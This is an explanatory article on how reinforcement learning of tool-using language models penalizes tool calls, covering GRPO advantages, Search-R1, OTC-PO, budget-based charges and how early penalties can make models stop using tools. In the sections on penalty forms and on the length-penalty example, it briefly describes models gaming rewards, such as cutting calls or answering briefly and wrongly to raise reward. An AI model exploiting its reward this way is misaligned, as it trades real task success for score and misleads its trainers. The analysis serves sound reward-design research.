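# Tool-Call Penalties and Penalty Warm-Up in Reinforcement Learning of Tool-Using Language Models

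## How models learn to use tools, and why trainers charge for each call

A tool-call penalty lowers a language model's reward in reinforcement learning each time the model calls an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Trainers apply it because models that learn to use tools often call them more than a task needs. Penalty warm-up means starting with no penalty, or a small one, and raising it to its full value later, so that the model can first learn what its tools are useful for. Trainers need to choose the penalty's size and timing together, because a bad combination can make the model stop using its tools altogether.

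A language model on its own generates text from what it learned in training. It cannot look up this morning's exchange rate, and it may get a long multiplication wrong. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format. A surrounding program detects the request, pauses the model, runs the search or code, and inserts the result into the text. The model then continues from there.

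### One training step

Reinforcement learning teaches models to use tools by trial and reward. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published a simple recipe for this in *Search-R1*. They gave small open models from the Qwen2.5 family a search engine over Wikipedia and a set of questions with known answers.

A training step begins with a question, which the model attempts several times. Researchers call the model the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next action, which here is a token (a word or piece of a word). The model picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, so its attempts differ. One complete attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer, is called a rollout. In Search-R1, the prompt allows any number of searches. Each search returns three passages, and the rollout ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit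 on actions.

A simple rule then sets the outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for good formatting, sound reasoning or sensible searching.

The last part of the step is the update, which makes better-than-average rollouts likelier. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the *DeepSeekMath* paper introduced in 2024. It scores each rollout against the others on the same question. If rollout i earned reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

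Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of four rollouts, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433.

| Rollout | Tool calls | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 5 | correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 2 | wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

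(Some programs divide by one less than the group size when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +0.5 and −1.5 instead. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on variants of GRPO, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it, within a limit on the size of each update. Text from the search engine is best left out of this calculation because the model did not write it. When Jin and colleagues included it, average accuracy across seven question sets was 34.3%, compared with 43.1% when they left it out.

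Because the advantage is relative, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In a group of eight, a correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one and +1 if it is one of four.

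This training works only if some rollouts contain working tool calls. A model that has never seen the call format may rarely produce a valid call, which leaves little to reinforce. Many trainers therefore begin with a cold start, which is supervised training on example transcripts of tool use. It teaches the model to write valid calls and use the results, and reinforcement learning then adjusts when and how often the model calls tools. A cold start is not always necessary. Jin and colleagues did without one, and *ReSearch* (2025) also trained models to search using GRPO without worked examples.

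The Search-R1 runs also show why a rising number of calls need not be a bad sign. Over roughly the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly dropped filler words, and its reward rose slowly. After that it searched increasingly often, and its reward rose substantially. It finally scored 43.1%, compared with 27.6% for the same model after reinforcement learning without a search engine, so much of the added searching was evidently useful.

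### Why needless calls go unpunished

In the table above, the rollout with five calls has the same advantage as the rollout with none. The update makes all five calls more likely, even if only one contributed to the answer, because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) describes tool overuse as a matter of incentives. When calls carry no penalty, any call that makes a correct answer more likely raises the expected reward, even if the increase is only one in ten thousand. The best policy is then to call a tool just in case. The reward neither encourages nor discourages calls that add nothing, so once they become a habit, there is little to reduce their number.

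Tool calls use resources even when the reward does not penalize them, most obviously money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) takes $5 per 1,000 queries as a standard price for a search service, and $0.60 per million tokens for text generated by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At those rates, one search costs as much as generating about 8,300 tokens, or a dozen pages of text.

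The output of one step, such as a tool call's result, becomes part of the input of the next, as Yang, Li and colleagues point out in their survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026). If each search returns 1,000 tokens and the model rereads its whole transcript after each one, then over ten searches it reads 55,000 tokens of results (1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 10,000). Servers can reduce the repeated computation by storing their work on the earlier text, but the results still fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

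Tool calls also make users wait, and in training they keep expensive hardware waiting. Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *TVCACHE*, timed rollouts on three kinds of task and found that tools took 43% of the time on average for work in a Linux terminal, 12% for questions about videos and 7% for database queries. During tool calls, the processors assigned to the rollout stood idle. At the 99th percentile of the terminal tasks, tools took over 92% of the time. In synchronous training the whole batch has to wait for its slowest rollout, so one long test run can delay the next training step (*BunshinRL*, 2026).

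Caching can also reduce the time spent on tool calls during training. Rollouts on the same question tend to repeat the same calls, so a cache can return stored results instead of running the tool again. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues used caching to cut the median time of a tool call by a factor of up to 6.9. In *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which trains a model to check images and text for misinformation, a cache reduced rollout time from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds per sample. But caching doesn't teach the model to make fewer calls, so the fees and delays return after deployment, when users bring new questions.

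### How much overuse researchers have measured

Deciding whether a call was needless requires knowing what would have happened without it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Search Wisely*, 2025) took transcripts from Search-R1 and a similar model, R1-Searcher, on four sets of questions that require combining several facts, and split them into steps. For each step where a model had searched, they had it answer the same sub-question again using only its memory and the text so far. R1-Searcher could have answered correctly without searching in 20.2% of its search steps, and Search-R1 in 27.7%.

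Wu and colleagues also looked at the steps where the models did not search, and found error rates of 63% for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. They count all of these errors as missed searches, which is probably an overestimate, since a search would not have corrected every one. Still, the same models appear to search too much at some steps and too little at others, and simply cutting the number of calls could make them miss more of the searches they need.

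Zeng and colleagues tracked the growth in tool calls during training. They gave Qwen2.5 models of three sizes a cold start, then trained them on mathematics problems with an outcome reward, a Python interpreter and a limit of 16 calls. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. For comparison, they had calculated a ceiling called tool@1024, which is the largest number of calls the model needed to reach a correct answer, averaged over the problems. The trained models consistently made more calls than this ceiling.

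The ceiling may not hold later in training. Zeng and colleagues measured it on the models just after the cold start, and a model that has since learned to solve harder problems may benefit from more calls. With tools, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 10% of the 2024 problems, and the fully trained version solved 40%.

Easy problems give better evidence of waste. For each model, the same study selected grade-school word problems that the model solved without tools in at least half of eight attempts, then let the model use Python on them. ReTool-32B, a model trained to reason with code, scored 98% on its easy problems without tools, yet averaged 3.1 calls per problem when it had Python. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10, Gemini 3 Pro 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.98. The six commercial and frontier models together averaged 0.53 calls on problems they could solve alone and 0.58 on those they could not, so whether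 they needed the tool made very little difference to how often they called it.

Accuracy on the easy problems also fell when tools were available, by 6.8 points on average for those six models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the clutter that calls add to the context. Some of the fall may instead come from how the problems were selected, because a model will tend to score lower on any second test of problems chosen for its good results without tools. The sorting also looks wrong for at least one model, since it classed 959 of 1,319 grade-school problems as too hard for Claude Haiku 4.5.

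Xie and colleagues measured how much earlier models could have stopped searching. For each question a model got right, they removed its searches one by one, starting with the last, and made it answer from what remained. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. This excess is clear only in hindsight, because a model cannot be sure at the time that it has seen enough. A separate test also suggests that extra searches add little. OpenAI's o4-mini got 57.4% of questions right with no searches, about 61% with a limit of three, and 60% with a limit of 19.

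Later measurements disagree about how common unnecessary calls are. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks chosen to be easy enough without tools. In an audit of agents that work with images, *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) rated only 69% of one model's calls as both necessary and used. But Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models, among them GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that 17 of them made a call at most 1.6% of the time on 250 questions that required no tool. The other two, both Llama-3.1 models, made calls 78% and 98% of the time. On questions that did require a tool, the models skipped it in 12% to 29% of cases.

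The amount of overuse seems to depend on the set-up at least as much as on the model, so these results don't show that newer models have outgrown the problem. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, made no needless calls in Soni's test, but Zeng and colleagues counted about one per easy problem for the same model. Soni told the model in the prompt when to call a tool and when to answer directly, and gave it look-up tools in fields such as finance and law, not a Python interpreter. None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026.

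In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested six models without telling them whether to use tools. The models called an unnecessary tool in 2.4% to 76% of trials, depending on the model. Offering a related but useless tool also reduced their accuracy on simple questions from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in fewer than one in twelve trials. For example, it could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but when given a weather look-up, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A penalty on tool calls would not correct this kind of failure, because it can happen without a call.

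The simplest remedy for actual overuse is to ask the model to call tools less, but the results are mixed. When Sun and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, it cut useful calls along with useless ones. For each call saved per task, accuracy fell by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B, given the same instruction, lost almost no accuracy. The models' internal states do seem to contain the information needed to choose better. A simple classifier read a model's internal state just before it began to write and, given one random task that required a tool and one that did not, ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time.

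Training can directly influence whether a model calls a tool by changing what earns reward. The trainer wants to eliminate calls where the model would have been right without them and keep those that turn a wrong answer into a right one. The trainer has to do this with a penalty that depends only on the number of calls.

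## Choosing the form and size of the penalty

Penalties based on the number of tool calls differ in the reward a wrong answer receives and in how much each additional call reduces the reward.

### A fixed charge per call

The simplest form subtracts the same amount for every call:

r = correct − λn

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, n is the number of tool calls in the rollout, and λ, the penalty coefficient, is the reward lost per call. With λ = 0.05, a correct answer after three calls earns 0.85. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, describes a search agent with a similar reward, which combines a correctness score with separate penalties for the number of calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

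A wrong answer earns −λn under this form. A wrong answer with no calls therefore earns 0, while one after three searches earns −0.15, so the model earns more by not searching on questions it would get wrong anyway.

A fixed penalty per call can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. At λ = 0.05, a correct answer after 21 calls gets a reward of −0.05, less than a wrong answer with no calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to additive penalties in general. Trainers can avoid the problem by keeping λ times the call limit below 1. With a limit of 16 calls, λ must be below 0.0625.

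### Charging only correct answers

A correctness gate applies the penalty only to rollouts with a correct answer:

r = correct × (1 − λn)

Every wrong answer now earns 0, whether it took no calls or ten, so failing cheaply no longer pays.

Several later papers build on a gated penalty called OTC-PO (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization), which dates from April 2025. Its designers, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, multiply the outcome reward by a number that shrinks as calls increase. There is one version for each of two training algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is older than GRPO, sees only one rollout per question in each update, so the multiplier depends on that rollout alone:

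r = correct × cos(nπ / (2n + c))

A larger constant c makes the penalty gentler. Wang and colleagues set c to the maximum number of calls, which was 4 for search. A correct answer then earns a reward of 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four. With c = 16, the first call would reduce the reward by 1.5%.

With GRPO, the reward can compare each rollout with the most economical success on the same question. Let k be the fewest calls in any correct rollout on that question. If k is 0, the cosine formula still applies. Otherwise the reward is

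r = correct × sin(nπ / (n + k))

This equals 1 when n = k and falls as n grows. A correct rollout with twice the minimum number of calls loses 13% of its reward, whatever k is. Wang and colleagues kept k as a running minimum throughout training, which they found more stable than recalculating it for each group.

They also tried adding the tool term to the outcome reward instead of multiplying the two, and found that the model could raise its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. But in their sum the tool term is worth up to 1, as much as a correct answer, so a wrong answer with no calls would still earn the full tool term. The result is therefore evidence against large additive terms, but weaker evidence against a small fixed penalty.

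Even with a gate, a wrong answer can earn more by using fewer calls. This can happen if the multiplier also applies to the small extra reward that many trainers give for a well-formatted answer. Wang and colleagues accept this, arguing that a wrong answer with few calls is better than one with many and that correct answers still earn far more.

Another gate appears in *Cost-Aware Retrieval-Augmentation Reasoning Models with Adaptive Retrieval Depth* (Hashemi, Rühle and Rajmohan, 2025), which extends Search-R1 so that the model can request more documents from a search. The PPO version subtracts a cost from the reward for a correct answer but never lowers that reward below 0.2, and a wrong answer earns 0. The GRPO version has no gate and subtracts a standardized cost from the advantage of every rollout, whether its answer is right or wrong.

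MMSearch-R1, an earlier model that searches with text and images, had a blunter rule, which *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes and tests. The rule multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.9 if the model used any tool, so calls after the first add no further penalty. In the *ProMMSearchAgent* test, this rule seemed to produce a "tool-shy" model that searched too little on questions requiring outside knowledge.

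### Charging only beyond a budget

A trainer may prefer not to penalize calls that are clearly part of the task. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on multi-step tasks using 343 tools across 20 services such as banking, email and travel booking. Each task has a reference solution, and the model gets partial credit for valid calls and for covering the reference steps.

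Partial credit of this kind encourages extra calls, because each one is another chance to match a step. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports this effect when training a model to use chemistry tools. When the reward counted only how many of the required calls the model made, the model averaged 18.33 calls per question, although 3.15 were enough. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the model ran out of calls without giving an answer. With rewards that also depended on the share of calls that were correct, the average was within 0.1 of the number required.

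Abdelaziz and colleagues instead set a budget B and charge for calls beyond it. If the reference solution has g calls,

B = g + βg (rounding βg up)

penalty = α × max(0, n − B) / B

With β set to 0.5, a task that takes four calls has a budget of six. With α = 0.5 and a weight of 0.15 on the whole term, making nine calls on that task would bring a very small penalty of 0.0375, since the other parts of the reward add up to as much as 1.3.

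The penalty has no correctness gate. A failed rollout keeps its partial credit but is penalized for any calls over the budget. Making no calls is still a poor strategy on these tasks because it earns no partial credit.

The number of extra calls allowed before the penalty begins may matter more than the size of the penalty. Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3-4B, with β = 0, so that the penalty began with the first call beyond the reference solution. Its score on a test of multi-turn tool use fell from 29.0 to 22.4, below the 25.0 it reached with no penalty. It also scored lower than with no penalty on a test of customer-service conversations (25.5 against 28.5), but higher on a third test (78.6 against 76.5). These differences may be partly noise, because the multi-turn score moved by 6.4 points when the researchers changed only the model that wrote the training conversations.

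*Harness-1* (2026), a search agent, uses an even milder penalty that starts at 20 turns and never exceeds 0.02. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) uses one of the stricter penalties, which halves most of the reward when a model makes twice as many calls as expected.

With any budget, it is hard to know how many calls a question should take. Reference solutions exist mainly for constructed tasks. *LightSearcher* (2025) does without one by combining a budget with a gate. A wrong answer earns nothing from the tool term, and a correct one earns e^(−λ × excess), where the excess is the number of calls above the fewest that have produced a correct answer to that question so far.

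### The same four rollouts under each form

The table shows scores for four rollouts on one question. The budget row assumes that the reference solution uses one call, so B = 2, and it uses 1 or 0 for correctness instead of partial credit.

| Form of reward | Correct, 1 call | Correct, 4 calls | Wrong, 0 calls | Wrong, 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed charge, λ = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.15 |
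| Fixed charge with a gate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| × 0.9 for any tool use | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| OTC-PO for PPO, c = 4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| OTC-PO for GRPO, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge beyond a budget of 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0 | −0.04 |

Only the two ungated forms give the wrong answers different rewards, and both give the higher reward to the one with no calls. OTC-PO penalises four calls by far the most, removing 41% to 50% of the reward.

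If a fifth rollout guesses without making any calls and happens to be right, it earns 1 under every form. With a gated fixed charge, this is more than the 0.95 earned by the rollout that looked the answer up. Under the GRPO version of OTC-PO, the guess also lowers k from 1 to 0, which reduces the score of the correct rollout with one call from 1.00 to 0.87 and that of the one with four calls from 0.59 to 0.50. If k is a running minimum, a single lucky guess keeps those scores lower for the rest of training.

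Guessing still does worse on average when the guesses are usually wrong, but guesses often succeed on questions with few possible answers, such as yes or no. An outcome reward also gives no credit for checking itself. Ye and colleagues address this by giving each training question a checklist of evidence and penalizing the model for any evidence it did not gather. A correct answer with no evidence then receives the same penalty as one given after gathering everything and using the whole budget. This method takes a good deal of preparation, since a judge model has to write the checklist for each question in advance.

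### Sizing the charge by its break-even gain

The break-even gain is how much one more call must raise the chance of a correct answer to offset its penalty. Suppose the model is right with probability p without the call and q with it. Under a fixed penalty of λ per call, the call increases expected reward if q − λ is greater than p. With λ = 0.05, a call must add 5 percentage points of accuracy to break even. Calls that help only in combination must offset their total penalty, so if a question takes three look-ups before the answer improves, together they must add 15 points.

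In the results from the previous section, access to search raised the accuracy of Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter model by 15.5 points, enough to offset the penalty for three searches per question at λ = 0.05. Allowing o4-mini up to three searches added less than 4 points, so the penalty for searching even once on every question would exceed the gain. But these gains are averages. Search might correct the answer to only one question in ten, and a model that can recognize that question should still search on it.

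With a gate, the first call raises the expected reward if q(1 − λ) is greater than p, so the break-even gain depends on how often the model is right without tools. The next table gives this gain in percentage points.

| Form of reward | Right 20% of the time without tools | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge, λ = 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fixed charge with a gate | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
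| × 0.9 for any tool use | 2.2 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| OTC-PO for PPO, c = 4 | 3.1 | 7.7 | cannot be repaid |

A gate penalizes calls lightly where the model usually fails and more heavily where it usually succeeds, which is roughly what a trainer wants. This effect is extreme in OTC-PO when the call limit is low. If a model is right 87% of the time without tools, even a call that guaranteed the correct answer would lower its expected reward.

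One way to choose λ is to divide the price of a search by the dollar value of a correct answer. Xie and colleagues quote a standard price of $5 per 1,000 searches, or half a cent per search. At that price, λ = 0.05 implies that a correct answer is worth 10 cents. If a correct answer is worth a dollar, λ = 0.005 covers the fees, and λ should be somewhat higher to account for waiting time.

Where delay is the main concern, it may be better to penalize time directly. Hashemi and colleagues found that their model took about seven times as long to generate a token as to read one. They compared a penalty on total tokens with a penalty on estimated time. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the token penalty gave slightly shorter transcripts (977 tokens against 991), but the time penalty gave faster answers (70 milliseconds against 84, and 103 with no penalty). Accuracy barely changed,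 from 49.7% with no penalty to 49.3% with the time penalty.

Hashemi and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient until accuracy on validation questions fell by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.01), then kept the highest value that had not caused such a drop. This method is practical, but it can miss a real loss of accuracy if the validation set is small or the significance threshold is as strict as theirs. Trainers who use it should also decide in advance how many points of accuracy they are willing to lose.

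GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of λ's size. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct, half with one call and half with four. The penalty is the only difference between their rewards, so their advantages are +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.05 or 0.0005. The size of λ matters when a group mixes right and wrong answers. On questions the model has mastered, a small λ can therefore reduce calls about as well as a large one, with less interference on other questions. This is a good reason to start with a small λ, whether it then stays constant or changes during training.

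### What users would charge

Fees and delays leave out how people feel about an agent's extra steps. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, estimated this from human choices. They built 58 ride-booking tasks in Chinese, in which an agent exchanges messages with a simulated user and calls tools such as place search and driver matching. People first did each task in the agent's role, which gave a normal number of tool calls and turns (messages to the user). Annotators then compared pairs of successful attempts at the same task and picked the more efficient one. From 320 of these judgments, Han and colleagues fitted a score:

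U = success × 0.8838^(extra calls) × 0.7829^(extra turns)

A failure scores 0, and only steps beyond the normal number reduce the score, so the measure combines a gate with a budget. An extra turn lowers the score about twice as much as an extra call, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 3.0 times. This is a reason to penalize a question more than a lookup when an agent can either look something up or ask the user.

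The score matched 78.7% of judgments on a separate set of tasks. It matched 90.6% when the two attempts differed in turns, but only 50%, no better than chance, when they differed only in tool calls. In those pairs, annotators preferred fewer calls 11 times and more calls 11 times. These choices were far from random, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 78% of such pairs. They seem to have depended on what the extra call did. A count of calls does not distinguish checking travel times to several pickup points, which may save the user trouble, from searching for the wrong restaurant, which does not.

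Han and colleagues designed the score to evaluate agents, and its value for tool calls would make a poor λ. The annotators compared only successful attempts, so they never had to weigh an extra call against a greater risk of failure. Their choices therefore don't show that avoiding an extra call is worth 12% of a success, even though the value seems to imply it.

### Whether a penalty can cut calls without losing accuracy

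Wang and colleagues trained some Qwen2.5 models to search using the OTC-PO multiplier in training, and others without it. They tested the models on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
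| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The larger model trained with PPO made 61% to 68% fewer calls at almost the same accuracy. It also beat the unpenalized version on all five question sets it had not trained on. The smaller model trained with PPO lost accuracy on both sets in the table. In mathematics, where the tool was a Python interpreter and the training method was GRPO, calls fell by half or more. Accuracy on the AIME competition fell by 3.3 points in three of four comparisons and stayed the same in the fourth. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a drop of 3.3 points is one problem.

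The search results probably overstate the penalty's benefit somewhat. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the penalized models to search only when they lacked knowledge, so the reward may not account for the whole drop in calls. Their baseline was weak too. For Search-R1 with the same 7B model and PPO, Hashemi and colleagues list 48.0% on Natural Questions and 43.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 44.9% and 38.0% in the table. The gains with GRPO may partly reflect unstable training, since Wang and colleagues observed early collapses that the penalty delayed.

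Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *ToolSciVer*. They trained models to decide whether the tables, charts and figures in a scientific paper support or refute a claim, using tools that extract table rows, read charts and zoom in on images. For one model, Qwen3.5-4B, they removed an OTC-style multiplier from the reward and changed nothing else.

| | Without the multiplier | With the multiplier |
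|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SciVer | 76.96% | 81.20% |
| Accuracy on MuSciClaims | 73.47% | 78.61% |
| Calls per example | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Tokens per response | 2,760 | 1,362 |

Accuracy rose by 4.24 and 5.14 points while calls fell by 30%. This is good evidence that a penalty need not reduce accuracy, although it comes from one small model, tested with a prompt that encouraged tool use. It is less clear why accuracy improved. Shorter transcripts may have contained less to confuse the model, or fewer responses may have reached the length limit before giving an answer. *Search-G1* (2026) reports a similar result. Averaged over four runs, removing the search penalty from its reward made the model search more and answer less accurately.

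Ye and colleagues obtained more mixed results when they trained newer Qwen3.5 models with OTC-PO. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that often take many tool calls, models of all three sizes made 39% to 50% fewer calls than before OTC-PO training and were about as accurate. On four sets of shorter questions that require combining facts, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 6 to 15 points. Its calls on HotpotQA fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question, which is too few when most questions depend on two separate facts. The 27-billion-parameter model almost stopped using tools after 300 training steps, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout, so they had to evaluate an earlier version.

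## How an early penalty can teach a model to stop calling tools

A penalty can teach a model to avoid tools even when λ is well below what a skilled model would gain from each call. Early in training, the model writes vague search queries and misreads the results, so a call does little to improve its chance of answering correctly. If the full penalty applies from the first step, calls reduce reward on average, and the model may stop making them before it has learned to use them.

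### A call that does not pay yet

Suppose, for illustration, that early in training a model answers 20% of questions correctly on its own and 23% after one search. The search adds 0.03 to the average reward, but a fixed penalty of λ = 0.05 turns that into a net loss of 0.02. Once the model has learned to search well, it might answer 50% correctly, and the same search would give a net gain of 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. But the update depends only on the rewards of the current rollouts, so it makes searching less likely now, even though searching would increase the reward later.

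*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives this result for GRPO with a cost on each tool. Let π₀ be the share of rollouts that answer directly, μ₀ their average reward, and μ_tool the average reward of the rest. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

rollouts that use a tool: −π₀(μ₀ − μ_tool)

rollouts that answer directly: (1 − π₀)(μ₀ − μ_tool)

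If half the rollouts search and searching lowers the reward by 0.02 on average, the average advantage is −0.01 for rollouts that search and +0.01 for those that don't. The effect is small and training is noisy, but the penalty keeps pushing the model away from searching as long as the gain from searching stays below λ.

The same derivation implies that training can favor a fairly good tool at first and later discourage its use. Suppose the average reward is 0.30 for direct answers, 0.29 for rollouts with a search and 0.25 for rollouts with a calculator, and the two tools are equally common. While few rollouts answer directly, the search rollouts beat the group average. Once more than two-thirds answer directly, the group average exceeds 0.29, and searching has a negative advantage, as using the calculator already did.

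All this assumes that the gain from a call would have grown with practice. The gain has two parts:

gain = (share wrong alone × fraction of these that a call corrects) − (share right alone × fraction of these that a call spoils)

In the example, a search might correct 10% of the wrong answers and spoil 25% of the right ones, which gives 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. To reach 0.30, the model has to get much better at correcting. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tracked both parts in two models that could crop and zoom into images. The rate at which calls corrected failures stayed flat in one model and rose early, then declined, in the other. Calls steadily became less likely to spoil answers that the model would otherwise have got right.

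If training only stopped the spoiling, the gain from a search in the example would rise to 0.08, which leaves 0.03 after the penalty instead of 0.25. So the harm from discouraging tool calls early in training depends on the task, and it is probably greater for search than for zooming. In the Search-R1 runs, which had no penalty, most of the improvement came only after the model began to search more.

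### When calls disappear from the rollouts

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the model samples, so a group of rollouts without tool calls provides no evidence that a call would have helped. If 20% of rollouts contain a call, about 17% of groups of eight contain none. That share rises to 66% when 5% of rollouts contain a call, and to 92% when 1% do.

The average push on the choice between calling and not calling is proportional to π(1 − π) times the difference in reward, where π is the share of rollouts with a call. When π is one half, the penalty in the example pushes calls down with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005. Suppose the trainer removes the penalty once π has fallen to 1%. The model has had little practice, so a search still adds only 0.03 to the reward, and the push back up is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.03, or about 0.0003, which is 17 times weaker than the earlier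 push down. The model can still recover, since the probability of a call never reaches exactly zero, but it may not do so within any reasonable training budget.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, describe the same dynamic in a model that starts each answer by choosing how much to reason. When one option has a slight edge, the model samples it more often, so training reinforces it more, and the model soon stops trying the others. In their first attempt, on number puzzles of uniform difficulty, the model settled on a single option. Their later design forces some rollouts in each group to use each option early in training, so that the model keeps getting evidence about all of them.

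In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) built a task in which an agent must read an access-control file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skips either step, the system reports success but changes nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Every method that relied on reward alone ended at zero success, including one that gave a bonus for reading the file, because the model never read it and so never received the bonus. Adding a single demonstration brought success on new cases to 100%. A penalized model differs in that it used to make the calls, but reward likewise cannot reinforce calls it no longer makes.

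Something similar happens with real tools. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to examine videos, a Qwen2.5-VL model made no tool calls in 520 training steps. The newer Qwen3-VL, trained with the same method, still made calls in 14.4% of its rollouts.

A model can also keep tool-use habits from early training. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was first rewarded for using its tools well and then only for correct answers. In the second stage, it still made 3 to 5 calls per sample, while a model rewarded only for correct answers throughout training made about one.

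Calling tools less does not always hurt performance, though. The model in *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) used its zoom tool in about 20% of rollouts at first and then stopped using it, even though there was no penalty per call. It still finished 1.1 points above a model that never had a tool, which scored 58.1%. The early calls may have helped it learn, or the difference may be noise, but it evidently did not need the tool much by the end.

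### A group with one right answer

Within a single group, the size of λ can matter a great deal or not at all, which averages don't show. For example, suppose four rollouts on one question make 0, 0, 2 and 2 calls, and only the third is correct. With a fixed penalty per call, the advantages are as follows.

| Rollout | Calls | Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.49 | +0.58 |
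| B | 0 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.49 | +0.58 |
| C | 2 | correct | +1.73 | +1.72 | +0.58 |
| D | 2 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.74 | −1.73 |

At λ = 0.05, the correct rollout, C, earns 0.90. The group mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.406, so C's advantage is 0.70 / 0.406 = +1.72, almost the same as without the penalty. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for two calls cancels the reward for a correct answer. C earns 0 and ties with the two wrong rollouts that made no call, so the update reinforces all three equally.

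The sum of the advantages of the rollouts that made calls (C and D) gives the group's overall push toward calling tools. It is +0.98 at λ = 0.05 and −1.15 at λ = 0.5, and it changes sign at λ = 0.25. Half of the rollouts with calls were right and none of the others were, so calling raised the average reward by 0.5 before the penalty. Each rollout with calls made two, so at λ = 0.25 the penalty cancels that gain.

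*ExpThink* (2026) tests the same tie in reward with a length penalty. At the harshest setting, a correct but long answer earned zero reward, the same as a wrong one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell to 7.92%, far below its starting accuracy.

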